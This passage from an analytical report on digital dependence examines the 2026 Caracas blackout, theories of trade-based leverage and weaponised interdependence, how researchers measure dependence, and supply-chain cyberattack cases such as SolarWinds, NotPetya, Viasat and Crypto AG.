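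In *The Space Force Showed Us Its Weapons Used in Iran and Venezuela*, Holliday (2026) interviewed a sergeant who had jammed satellites to protect the raiders. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) relays a journalist's account of a US court ruling which confirmed that the operation had used Anthropic's AI model Claude, for a purpose that remains secret. Named officials have confirmed spying through networks and some kind of cyber disruption, but none has confirmed a cyberattack on the grid.

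### The damaged substations

The evidence of physical damage is public and much more specific. Videos and photographs that Brumfield collected for CyberScoop show bullet marks, wrecked equipment, blown-out doors and leaking oil at two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. Other footage shows fires still burning at a third substation, at Fuerte Tiuna. Earl Shockley, a grid operations engineer for forty years, recognised the holes in the walls as the kind that .50-calibre bullets leave.

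Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in conflicts, published map coordinates for the first two sites after an independent researcher matched the images to real locations. The sites are about three kilometres apart, so stray fire from the fighting at the compound is unlikely to explain the damage at both.

Airwars also reproduces a statement by Corpoelec, the state power company, that the attack had put four transmission lines out of service. On 4 January, the day after the raid, Corpoelec still listed more than 40 districts and housing areas without electricity. According to the energy ministry, Panamericana supplies some of them, such as Prado de María and parts of Coche. The government had reasons to exaggerate, since its president had just been seized. But the images, the coordinates and the list of districts without power agree with one another, which makes physical damage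 the best-supported explanation for the long outages.

The grid specialists Brumfield interviewed went further and said the visible damage was enough to cause all the outages observed. Patrick Miller, who runs the security company Ampyx Cyber, asked why anyone planning to shoot up substations would also need hackers. There could still have been a second cause, and some experts think they see signs of one.

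Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that the lights went out at once, without the usual flicker, and that several substations had power again within two hours, too soon for bombed equipment to be repaired. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer with a team in the country, told CyberScoop that the affected areas were dark for a couple of hours. But experts there took this as a sign of a physical attack, because hackers could have ended an outage within minutes.

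Both sides cite the two-hour figure, but it is weak evidence for either. Engineers can often supply a district through another line before repairing the damaged one. An outage caused by a cyberattack can also last longer than two hours, as the nearly six-hour outage in Ukraine in 2015 showed.

The size of the blackout is a more useful clue to its cause. Damage at three substations could easily explain a local outage, but probably not a blackout across most of a large city, which is what Trump described. Aguana, however, said that a widespread blackout "was never a thing" for the team in Venezuela, and Miller, who has contacts in the industry across South America, had seen no proof of one. If they are right, the substation damage could explain most of the outage without a cyberattack.

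Other methods could account for an instant and partly reversible outage. A graphite bomb scatters conductive fibres that short-circuit electrical equipment without necessarily destroying it. SecurityWeek notes that military experts suggested one in the first days, and RUSI treats such bombs as part of the operation but doesn't explain its basis for this. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

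The boldest claim for hacking comes from *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (Zonouz, 2026). Zonouz, a computer engineer at Georgia Tech, asserts that manipulated control systems caused the blackout, not bombed towers or cut lines. Zonouz and colleagues have shown in tests that malicious software can replace an operator's commands while sending normal-looking readings to the control room. The essay offers no evidence that this happened in Caracas, and it appeared more than two weeks after the pictures of the substations.

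### How hacking and strikes could fit together

Most of the specialists Brumfield interviewed suspect a combination that began long before the raid. Intruders in the grid's networks could have spent months learning where the power flows and which single failures would cut a district off from the grid. Planners could then have used that knowledge to choose their targets.

On the night itself, hackers might have opened circuit breakers for a few minutes to confuse the defenders and blind their radar. Gunfire and missiles would have followed to stop engineers from closing the breakers again. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, describes the cyberattack in such a plan as a temporary measure that helps more missiles get through.

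This sequence would produce the pattern the unnamed officials described, with a short outage for many people and a long one near the base. It also matches the order of events in Caine's account. But a severe fault at a substation can trip breakers elsewhere for a few minutes, so the same pattern could have occurred without hacking.

RUSI gives reasons to doubt that commanders would have relied on a cyberattack. Once a military operation is under way, bombs are more reliable. Using secret access to a network also risks exposing it, and that access may have been more useful afterwards for spying on the government that stayed in place. The think tank accepts that hackers might have served as a back-up, or might have cut power in places the bombs could not reach. A cyberattack on the Caracas grid is plausible, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from anonymous sources.

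### The 2019 blackout and the attack on the oil company

Venezuela's grid was prone to failure even without an attack. The Guri dam supplies about 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity, and the government never built enough other capacity to cover a drought or a broken line. It declared emergencies and rationed power in 2010, 2013 and 2016. RUSI blames corruption, poor maintenance and the reliance on one source. *Reforming Venezuela's electricity sector* (Sabatini, 2021) links the grid's decline to the collapse of the Venezuelan state as a whole.

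In 2019 at least 18 of Venezuela's 23 states lost power, and 26 deaths were reported as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running. Maduro accused the United States of an "electromagnetic attack" and a cyberattack but produced no evidence. Most experts blamed a fire that had destroyed transmission lines between the dam and Caracas. The 2019 blackout should therefore not be counted as an American cyberattack, although it is sometimes mentioned alongside the 2026 one.

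In January 2026, US forces damaged substations inside Caracas. The streets those substations serve would have gone dark wherever the electricity came from, so the dam does little to explain this blackout either.

Responsibility for the December 2025 attack on PDVSA, the state oil company, is harder to judge. The attack reportedly halted oil cargo deliveries. It came just after US forces seized the Skipper, a tanker carrying nearly two million barrels. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observed that an American operation would make sense because disrupting PDVSA would add to the pressure from the seizure. But criminals also attack oil companies, and PDVSA's accusation against Washington remains unconfirmed.

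The evidence for earlier American operations is somewhat better. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) summarises CNN reporting that, during Trump's first term, the CIA disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service and Cyber Command interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries protecting him. Both operations worked as intended, but Maduro stayed in power, which fits the generally poor record of cyber operations as a means of coercion. The sources are again anonymous, and the targets were security forces, so even if the reports are accurate, they are weak evidence about whether the United States is ready to harm civilians.

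A later article in Lawfare suggests that Washington could further disrupt the grid, the ports or PDVSA to pressure Venezuela's new government if it resisted American demands. There is no public evidence that the United States has tried this.

### What the blackout is evidence for

People on all sides of the debate about digital dependence cite the Caracas blackout, often without asking what it would take for the case to support their claim. One way to check is to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds someone gave the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards. If the ratio is close to 1, even dramatic evidence should hardly change anyone's mind.

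Some invented numbers can show how the blackout might change someone's confidence that the US government is willing to cut off civilians' electricity in a hostile, weaker country when it has an important purpose. Suppose a willing government has a 60 percent chance of doing so during a raid like this one, and an unwilling government has a 5 percent chance of causing a blackout by accident. A blackout is then 12 times as likely if the government is willing. Someone who had thought the claim as likely as not should now give it odds of 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. The result is the same whether a cyberattack or gunfire caused the blackout.

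The blackout is weak evidence that relying on American technology makes a country much easier to black out. A force with 150 aircraft could have cut power to the area around the base no matter who made the substation equipment. The probability of a blackout might therefore be 95 percent if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which would raise a 50 percent belief in the claim to only 51 percent.

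| Claim | Evidence | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US is willing to cut civilians' power in a hostile country | The blackout | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| The US used a cyberattack on the Caracas grid | Unnamed officials' accounts | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 70% |
| The US is willing to do the same to a friendly country | The blackout | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
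| Relying on US technology makes a blackout much easier | The blackout | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

Readers who put in their own numbers will get very different ratios for a cyberattack, depending on how much they trust anonymous officials. The ratio for dependence stays near 1 as long as the raid would probably have cut the power with or without that dependence. Proof that hackers had entered through an American product, or that an American supplier had helped them, would change that ratio, but none has appeared.

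The blackout is strong evidence that the United States is willing to cut a country's power in a military confrontation, but only slight evidence that it would turn off services for a paying ally. The United States had indicted Maduro and did not recognise him as president, and its forces cut the power to help a raid that was over in a few hours. It could have done this even if it would never do the same to a friendly country. The risk to friendly countries matters most to the wider argument, since most of the governments that worry about American cloud services and AI models are on good terms with Washington.

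### Who supplied the grid, and what sanctions did to it

The low ratio for dependence would be easier to defend if Venezuela had used little American equipment. Public records of who supplied the grid's controls are old and incomplete, but the easiest to find point to European suppliers. ABB, a Swiss-based engineering company, announced contracts in Venezuela that included computerised protection and control equipment for a large new substation (ABB, 2002). *Pour que le « pétrole bleu » coule à flots* (Colmenares, Rubinstein and Florez, 2006) describes ABB's later contract for new control and protection systems at the Guri dam, intended to keep the plant running for another 30 years. The work covered 20 generating units, according to T&D World's *ABB wins 800 kV substation order Venezuela*, and ABB was also to supply high-voltage switchgear made in Sweden.

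These contracts concern the dam and the long-distance network, not the smaller city substations that US forces damaged. An infrastructure security expert told Axios that Venezuela runs 50-year-old equipment alongside new controllers. Some of the parts may well be American. Zonouz has found that controllers from major international manufacturers share third-party software components, so a flaw in one component can expose several brands. But Zonouz adds that the American grid relies on the same technologies and supply chains. Any skilled attacker could exploit a shared flaw, and it gives the supplier country no special advantage.

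Some would conclude instead that isolation had weakened the Caracas grid and that closer ties with foreign suppliers would have strengthened it. This view has some merit, because sanctions made it harder for Venezuela to replace old equipment. Montgomery calls the result a "poorly defended, underfunded, under-resourced network" that was easy to hack. Daniel partly disagrees, since very old equipment can be harder to reach remotely.

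But sanctions cannot be the main cause of the decay, because the government was already rationing electricity in 2010, seven years before the first broad American financial sanctions. Even a modern, well-kept substation would not have survived heavy gunfire.

Sanctions hurt Venezuela's grid because it depended on foreign parts and expertise that the country could not replace. Since the raid, Venezuela's new government has approached Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Power about repairs, and investment in the grid is waiting partly on authorisations from Washington. The years-long shortage of parts involved no hacking, but it is better evidence of the danger of dependence than the blackout is.

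## When dependence becomes vulnerability

Venezuela's grid needed foreign spare parts, but the country could have gone without many other imports for years. Likewise, using a foreign supplier's digital technology makes a country dependent only if something important relies on that technology, people outside the country control it, and the country can't replace it quickly.

What counts as "quickly" depends on how long users can wait. A hospital may need its patient records back within hours, while a statistics office can wait months for its archive. If one foreign cloud company holds both, and moving them would take three weeks, the country depends on that company for the records but hardly at all for the archive.

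A country's vulnerability depends more on who can stop a service than on who owns it. A government can usually take over a foreign-owned data centre on its territory. If local engineers can run it without the parent company's software, the country does not depend on the owner. But customers of a locally owned firm that resells Microsoft's cloud still depend on Microsoft.

Import levels and market share can also be poor measures of vulnerability. A country might import every keyboard it uses and still go a year without deliveries with little disruption. Losing a company with 2 percent of the software market could do more harm than losing a search engine with 80 percent of a country's users, if the company runs the system that settles payments between banks and the search engine can be replaced in an afternoon.

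### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a supplier can turn such reliance into power. He described two effects of trade. The supply effect is that trade brings a country goods that make it stronger, including in war. The influence effect is that its trading partners would suffer if the trade stopped, which gives them a reason to do what it wants.

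Hirschman argued that this influence was stronger the more the partner gained from the trade, and the longer and more painful it would be to adjust to losing it. It also grew if people in the partner country earned their living from the trade and pressed their government to stay on good terms. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian writing on interest.co.nz, sees both effects in today's trade conflicts and adds that cross-border finance, which was largely inactive when Hirschman wrote, has become another means of pressure.

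Hirschman's account implies that when a foreign service stops, a country loses what it gained from using it. Any service worth buying therefore brings some exposure.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew the distinction between sensitivity, the immediate loss, and vulnerability, the loss that remains after adjustment. *Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1977, gives the example of two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first. If only one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

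Keohane and Nye consider vulnerability the better guide to power, because a country that can easily escape a loss has little reason to give in. They also count political will as part of the ability to adjust. The United States had the resources to use less foreign oil after 1973, but Americans could not agree on an energy policy, which slowed the response.

### Two countries lose the same service

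Countries that are equally sensitive to an outage can differ widely in how vulnerable they are. In a hypothetical case, countries A and B use the same foreign service, and each loses $2 million a day when it stops. After 5 days, A switches to a worse substitute, and its losses fall to $400,000 a day. B needs 90 days to do the same.

A cut-off costs the daily loss before adjustment times the days spent adjusting, plus the smaller daily loss afterwards times the days that remain. In an 18-day cut-off, A loses 5 × 2 + 13 × 0.4 = 15.2 million. B has not adjusted by then and loses 18 × 2 = 36 million.

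| Length of the cut-off | Cost to A (millions) | Cost to B (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 18 days | 15.2 | 36 | 20.8 |
| 90 days | 44 | 180 | 136 |
| 180 days | 80 | 216 | 136 |

A and B are equally sensitive, but B is far more vulnerable. The two countries look the same for the first five days, so getting through a few short outages teaches a country little about how it would cope with a long one. The difference stops growing after day 90 because both countries are using a substitute by then.

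B is more vulnerable than A by Keohane and Nye's definition, which measures vulnerability by what adjustment costs over a period of time. B needs 85 more days to adjust, and those days cost it 136 million. The two are equally vulnerable only if vulnerability means the final daily loss, which is 0.4 million for both.

### Control of network hubs

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly had pairs of countries in mind. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks that many countries share. New users tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to save money, but the state that controls a hub can use it against other states. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

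Farrell and Newman's clearest case is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, the New York bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system. European banks and American competitors were afraid of having to depend on it, so they built SWIFT together and placed it near Brussels. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using SWIFT to send over 6.5 billion messages a year, and a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative.

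According to Farrell and Newman, controlling a hub lets a state watch the traffic (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect) only under certain conditions. Most traffic must pass through a few hubs that users cannot easily avoid. The state must have physical or legal control over those hubs, as well as laws and agencies that let it give orders to their operators. If the hubs are spread over several countries, those countries have to act together.

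To use a network against others, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. SWIFT is in Belgium, but the EU had no agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it used SWIFT against others only when its members agreed unanimously. The United States could conduct surveillance online by ordering American companies to hand over foreigners' data, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that it had no means of making those companies cut other states off. Several US administrations had also thought that an open internet served American interests better.

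That second limit has weakened, at least for AI. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two leading models offline. Farrell and Newman had warned that governments may change their laws and agencies when they see new threats. A supplier state can therefore change the legal limits its customers rely on today.

The theory fits some digital services better than others. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks use it, so a better rival is useless until most of them switch too. A ministry that rents cloud servers gains little from other ministries using the same company, and it can leave on its own, though perhaps at great expense. Its dependence is closer to that of one buyer on one seller. The cloud companies resemble hubs because the three largest are all under one country's law, so that country's government can put pressure on many others at once.

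Keohane and Nye were more optimistic about networks in later work, expecting several hubs to develop and differences between countries to shrink over time. Nye also argued that a state will hesitate to attack countries whose economies are entangled with its own, because the attack would hurt it too. Farrell and Newman answer that large hubs usually attract still more users. They accept that some markets work differently, such as oil, which has so many sellers that no single state can control access to it.

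Another objection is that using a hub as a weapon gives everyone else a reason to build an alternative. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the infrastructure for international communication and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by developing wireless technology. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman make this point themselves, citing Drezner's argument that the greatest danger to American power would be losing its allies, who control many of the other hubs or could build their own.

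This objection is sound over decades, but it does little to help a country that loses a service this year. Chip factories take years to build, and small countries usually cannot create an alternative alone. They have to wait for a larger state to do so, which may leave them dependent on that state. The prospect of losing customers does give a supplier state a reason to hold back, but that reason weakens once customers have started to leave anyway.

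A bargaining advantage may also fail to produce a result. Keohane and Nye write that "a lot is often lost in the translation" of resources into outcomes. Their example is North Vietnam, which was much weaker than the United States but more willing to suffer. In a 1978 article, Hirschman made a related criticism of his own 1945 book. He argued that a large country has many partners to think about, while a small country that depends on one large partner studies it closely and works hard to loosen its hold.

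### Hard cases

How vulnerable a country is to losing foreign services depends on what might interrupt them. A country that divides its ministries between Amazon and Microsoft, and can move any of them from one to the other, is well protected if either company fails or raises its prices. But both companies are under US law, so one order could stop both. The country might need 5 days to adjust to losing one company and 90 days to adjust to an order from Washington.

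A country with one American and one Chinese supplier avoids that problem only if each can take over the other's work. Suppose each government has a 5 percent chance of ordering a cut-off in any given year, and the two decisions are independent. If each supplier can run everything, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If the American supplier runs the hospitals' systems and the Chinese supplier runs the tax system, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent. That is nearly twice the risk with a single supplier, although each loss would be smaller.

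It is also optimistic to assume that the two suppliers would act independently. A crisis between Washington and Beijing could lead both to restrict exports in the same month, or one to demand that its customers drop the other. Using two suppliers may also allow two foreign governments to obtain the country's data.

A country that writes its own software but maintains it badly has a different problem. For example, a ministry might run a tax system that its staff wrote in the 1990s and that nobody there fully understands any more. By the definition above, the country is not dependent, because no foreigner can switch the system off. It may still lose more days of service each year than a neighbour that rents a foreign cloud. Most people would call such a system vulnerable, but "fragile" is more exact, because no supplier gains power from its weakness. The country may still depend on the foreign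 chips and operating systems that the software runs on.

Finally, a supplier may need something from its customer. Dutch ministries rely heavily on American software, but American chip companies need machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced kind. This makes a cut-off less likely because the United States would have losses too, although Dutch losses would be just as large if it happened.

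In the two-country example, suppose the supplier also loses 1 million a day while it withholds the service. Its total losses would overtake A's after about 13 days and B's after 240 days. A can expect the supplier to lose patience fairly soon, while B would have to hold out for most of a year. This comparison assumes that the government ordering the cutoff cares about the company's losses. It may not care much if it thinks national security is at stake.

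### How researchers measure dependence

A and B differ only in how many days each needs to find a substitute. The common measures of dependence omit this number, and most instead record how much of a country's technology is foreign.

The *Digital Dependence Index* (2022), from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, covers the G20 members along with Estonia, Israel, Singapore and Kenya. It combines scores for hardware, software and patents into a single number from 0 (no technology comes from foreign suppliers) to 1 (all of it does). Scores for 2019 ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. In *Digital Autonomy?*, Mayer and Lu (2023) report that the United States had the lowest score and describe European countries as still "highly vulnerable".

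That description goes further than the data. CASSIS labels every score above 0.5 as vulnerability and cites Keohane and Nye for the word, but they had warned against inferring vulnerability from import shares. They pointed out that the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite (aluminium ore), but that this did not prove it was vulnerable, because the figure did not show what a substitute would cost.

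The index also has practical weaknesses. CASSIS could not find figures for each country's total demand for digital equipment, so it divides imports by the sum of imports and exports. Germany imported equipment worth 101 billion dollars in 2010 and exported 67 billion, which gives a score of 0.60. A country can lower this score by exporting more televisions, even though that would not help it replace a foreign operating system. CASSIS had no data on trade in digital services for Saudi Arabia and South Africa, so it gave both the average of the other countries. A poor country can also score well simply because it uses little technology. The index has no separate indicator for cloud services or AI models. CASSIS is extending it to 51 countries in the *Digital Dependence Index 2.0*.

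Trade statistics can make a dependent economy look like a net exporter. Official figures show that the EU had a digital trade surplus of 145 billion dollars in 2024, according to Vodafone (2026), a partner in the University of Bonn's research. But many American technology companies sell to the rest of the world from Ireland, and statisticians count those sales as European exports. The University of Bonn (2026) calculates that without these companies, the EU had a deficit of more than 350 billion dollars over 2022 to 2024.

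Spending is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure how much users depend on a product. A summary from the European Parliament (2025) estimates that about 264 billion euros a year go to foreign cloud and software vendors. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025) finds that American firms dominate every major layer of software in Europe. Some of the 264 billion euros buys products that users could drop immediately. Free software that a few volunteers maintain abroad adds nothing to the total, though a bank may be unable to operate without it.

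#### Where government websites are hosted

Researchers can observe websites directly instead of relying on trade figures. *Of Choices and Control* (2024), by Rashna Kumar and colleagues, examined government sites in 61 countries. The Internet Society reports that third-party providers host 62 percent of the addresses. But most of the addresses are on servers in the government's own country, according to *ACM IMC 2024* (2024), a summary from Universidad de Buenos Aires, one of the universities involved.

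Some governments, however, host a large share of their addresses abroad. The Internet Society's *Who Hosts the Government?* reports that Morocco hosts about a third of its government addresses in France and New Zealand about 40 percent in Australia. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages from servers around the world, serves 49 governments and hosts up to 72 percent of one government's content.

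A server's location shows which country's police could seize it, but not who else could switch it off. A Cloudflare server in a country's own capital counts as domestic, but the US government could still order the company to shut it down. For this reason, *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) records where the hosting company has its headquarters. Debates about American dominance can obscure the fact that some countries depend on a regional power instead. In Turkmenistan, Russian companies host 33 percent of the leading websites, while local companies host only 4 percent. Czech companies host 26 percent of Slovakia's leading websites, and Iranian companies host more than 20 percent of Afghanistan's.

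These figures cover only what the public can see. A ministry may host its home page on a foreign server but keep its tax records on its own premises, or the reverse. The studies also give every site the same weight, so a tourism page counts as much as a page where people apply for benefits.

Other researchers trace the route that internet traffic takes between citizens and their government's websites. Snoeren (2025), in *Country-in-the-Middle*, used a trial in 149 countries and a closer study of 11 to look for countries that this traffic passes through even though neither the citizen nor the website is there. *Pushing boundaries* (2023) found that such traffic regularly crosses borders and that geopolitical rivals sometimes use the same hosting network.

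These studies are more useful for judging the risk of surveillance than the risk of a cut-off, because traffic can usually take another route if a country blocks it. Surveillance is also limited, since most government sites now encrypt their connections. A country that the traffic passes through can generally see which site a person visits but cannot read the contents.

#### Counting countries with AI computing power

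The New York Times reported in June 2025 that a University of Oxford count had found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the centres that other organisations could rent for AI work.

The first number is more striking, but the second is more useful because it shows who can withdraw the service. Neither includes every computer that could be used in an emergency. A university or ministry may have enough chips to run a modest open-weight model, even if no large cloud company has built an AI data centre in the country. A country can also be among the 32 because of a single American-owned centre, and it could lose access to that centre on the same day that a neighbour loses the computing power it rents from abroad.

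## Whether foreign technology lets attackers in or keeps them out

Premise 2 is that dependence on foreign technology makes cyberattacks easier to carry out or worse to suffer. McGillion (2026) agrees in *Why countries shouldn't outsource their cyber security*, and expects the most resilient nations to be those that can see inside their own machines. The opposing view is that a large foreign company usually looks after computers better than a small ministry can. Well-known cases support each view.

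### Break-ins through trusted updates

Supply-chain attacks often use software updates. Many programs regularly download and install the latest version from their maker's server. The customer's computer may check a digital signature, which shows that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The check can't detect changes that an intruder in the maker's network made before the signing. One break-in can therefore give the intruder access to thousands of networks, including well-defended ones.

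SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company and first inserted test code. From February 2020 it hid a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access, in a file that SolarWinds sent out with its updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received it. FireEye, a security company, found the intrusion in its own systems only in November.

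The White House later said the Russians had used the backdoor on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1 percent of the customers who had received the update. The Russians were spying, but they could have used the same access to install a wiper. The main victims were American agencies that used American software.

In June 2017, the NotPetya wiper spread through M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to send tax information to the government. According to Lawfare, the hackers redirected computers looking for an M.E.Doc update to a server in France that they controlled. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but even its makers could not have restored the files.

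The damage soon spread beyond Ukraine. *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* reports at least hundreds of victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. The six officers charged have not stood trial.

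The hackers behind NotPetya were targeting Ukraine, and they spread it through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program, because so many businesses there used it. The Danish shipping company Maersk caught NotPetya through its Ukrainian office. For Maersk, M.E.Doc was foreign software that it needed to do business in Ukraine.

NotPetya also relied on American technology. Once inside a network, it spread partly through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool that hackers had reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix three months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it reach computers that did have the fix.

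More recent cases involve smaller countries and foreign products. In 2025 hackers took over the system that distributes updates for Notepad++, a free text editor that many programmers use. Digital Terminal, a trade site, reports that the hackers targeted a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial institution in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. The hackers replaced their malware and delivery methods about once a month, which made them harder to detect.

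Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026) describes a campaign against governments in Southeast Asia through TrueConf, a Russian video-conferencing product that customers can run on their own servers. A flaw in how the program checked its updates let anyone who controlled such a server send a malicious file to every computer connected to it. Running foreign software on local machines protects a customer from being cut off, but these governments were still exposed to the flaw.

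### The satellite network that failed across Europe

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops began their full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems started going offline. They were part of KA-SAT, a network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through an incorrectly configured VPN appliance, a device for secure remote access. They then reached the part of the network that controls customers' modems and used genuine management commands to overwrite data the modems needed to connect.

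The attack disconnected most of the active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of Viasat's satellite network. Viasat says the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the wind turbine manufacturer Enercon could no longer monitor about 5,800 turbines remotely, although they kept generating electricity. In May 2022, the EU, the UK and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

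The Viasat attack is good evidence that sharing a foreign service can make a country suffer from somebody else's war. German wind farms were presumably not the target, but they lost their connection because they used the same network as Ukrainian customers. The attack is weaker evidence that foreign ownership made the break-in easier, since a Ukrainian operator could have made the same mistake with a VPN appliance. Viasat found "no evidence of any supply-chain interference", though this is the company's account of its own failure.

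Responsibility for the network was also split. Viasat had bought it in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the European satellite company Eutelsat, still ran it on Viasat's behalf. Ukrainian customers had no say in how either company configured its equipment, and most customers had bought the service from distributors rather than directly from Viasat.

The repair also depended on the foreign company. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but that replacing them was often quicker. It had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March. A small local operator might have struggled to find that many.

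### A supplier that belonged to intelligence agencies

In all these cases, the supplier was a victim too, but a foreign intelligence service can also control the supplier, as happened with Crypto AG. The Swiss company sold cipher machines, which turn messages into code, to governments around the world for decades after the Second World War. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970. A Washington Post investigation, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), found that the two agencies rigged the machines so they could easily read customers' messages.

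Choosing a neutral country's product did not protect buyers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a blog's partial translation of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, points out that Switzerland's neutral image makes companies based there attractive as cover. Swiss police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it, and Swiss foreign intelligence, which had known since 1993, did not tell them. A foreign ministry in Latin America or Asia would have had little chance of finding out.

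The inquiry believes that Swiss authorities never received Crypto AG's weak machines, because they could inspect the devices they bought and influence the design. It concludes that governments should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because they can inspect devices this way only if the company develops and makes them in the government's own country.

The inquiry also found evidence that complicates this advice. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, Swiss officials learned that a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large corporations. The broadcaster SRF later named it as Omnisec. Buying from a Swiss company did not protect the government, but it made the problem easier to find and repair.

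Few smaller countries could copy even that. Switzerland had its own encryption industry and specialists who could analyze the machines' methods. Its intelligence service also got some of its knowledge of weak encryption with American consent. A country without such experts gains little from a supplier's offer to let it inspect a product, and a domestic company that nobody can check may be no safer than a foreign one.

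### Russian security software and Moldovan public services

Since 2022 Russia has had strong reasons and plenty of time to replace foreign software. One of its domestic products is ViPNet, a program for building secure networks. In July 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) reported that hackers had been using ViPNet's update system to attack large organisations in government, energy, transport and other sectors since at least May. They put a malicious file in the update program's folder, and the program loaded it each time the computer started. Another of their tools deleted entries from ViPNet's logs to hide their activity.

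This method let the hackers keep their access and hide it behind a trusted program. Kaspersky does not explain how they first got onto the computers, so ViPNet may not have been the original way in. It links the campaign to a Chinese-speaking group with low confidence and warns that the clues could be false.

*Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus* (Antoniuk, 2026) connects the campaign to a wider operation that had begun by April 2022. In at least one case, the hackers tried to steal documentation for specialised Russian software. Replacing American products may have made Russia less vulnerable to an American cut-off, but it did not keep out foreign spies. Domestic software used only by one country's government and industry may even attract spies, because a flaw in it gives them access to exactly the organisations they want to reach.

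Hackers took Moldovan citizens' data in October 2026 without needing to break into a supplier. *Moldova, un cittadino su tre nelle mani degli hacker* (Fadda, 2026) describes a state service that was open to the internet without a login.

In *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemelor publice din Republica Moldova, pas cu pas* (2026), PRO TV Chișinău interviewed Mihai Lupașcu, head of Moldova's cybersecurity agency. Lupașcu said that the government applications were several years old and that the hackers had used AI to find and exploit flaws in them. At first the hackers made too few requests to set off an alarm. The agency heard of the incident only on 23 October, four days after they had started looking for a way in.

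Moldova's trouble came from old code, weak monitoring and divided responsibility. One government body develops the platforms, another runs the equipment, and Lupașcu's agency, which is about two years old, manages neither. A foreign provider would not necessarily have noticed an unprotected service, because cloud customers are usually responsible for the applications they build. But larger providers sell tools that warn of unusual traffic, and Moldova is only now planning a centre to watch for it.

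### Sorting the cases

The table sorts these cases and several from earlier in the report by how the intruders got in. "Foreign" and "domestic" are relative to the main victims' country. A "local error" is a mistake by the victims, such as leaving a service without a password.

| Case | Main victims | Way in | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, from 1970 | Governments around the world | Machines rigged by the supplier's owners | Foreign product |
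| Albania, 2022 | Government | Old flaw in Microsoft SharePoint | Foreign product |
| Viasat, 2022 | Customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Provider's badly configured VPN appliance | Foreign product |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Organisations in the Philippines, El Salvador and Vietnam | Update system | Foreign product |
| Romania, 2025 | Government organisation | Flaws in Microsoft operating systems | Foreign product |
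| TrueConf, 2026 | Southeast Asian governments | Update flaw | Foreign product |
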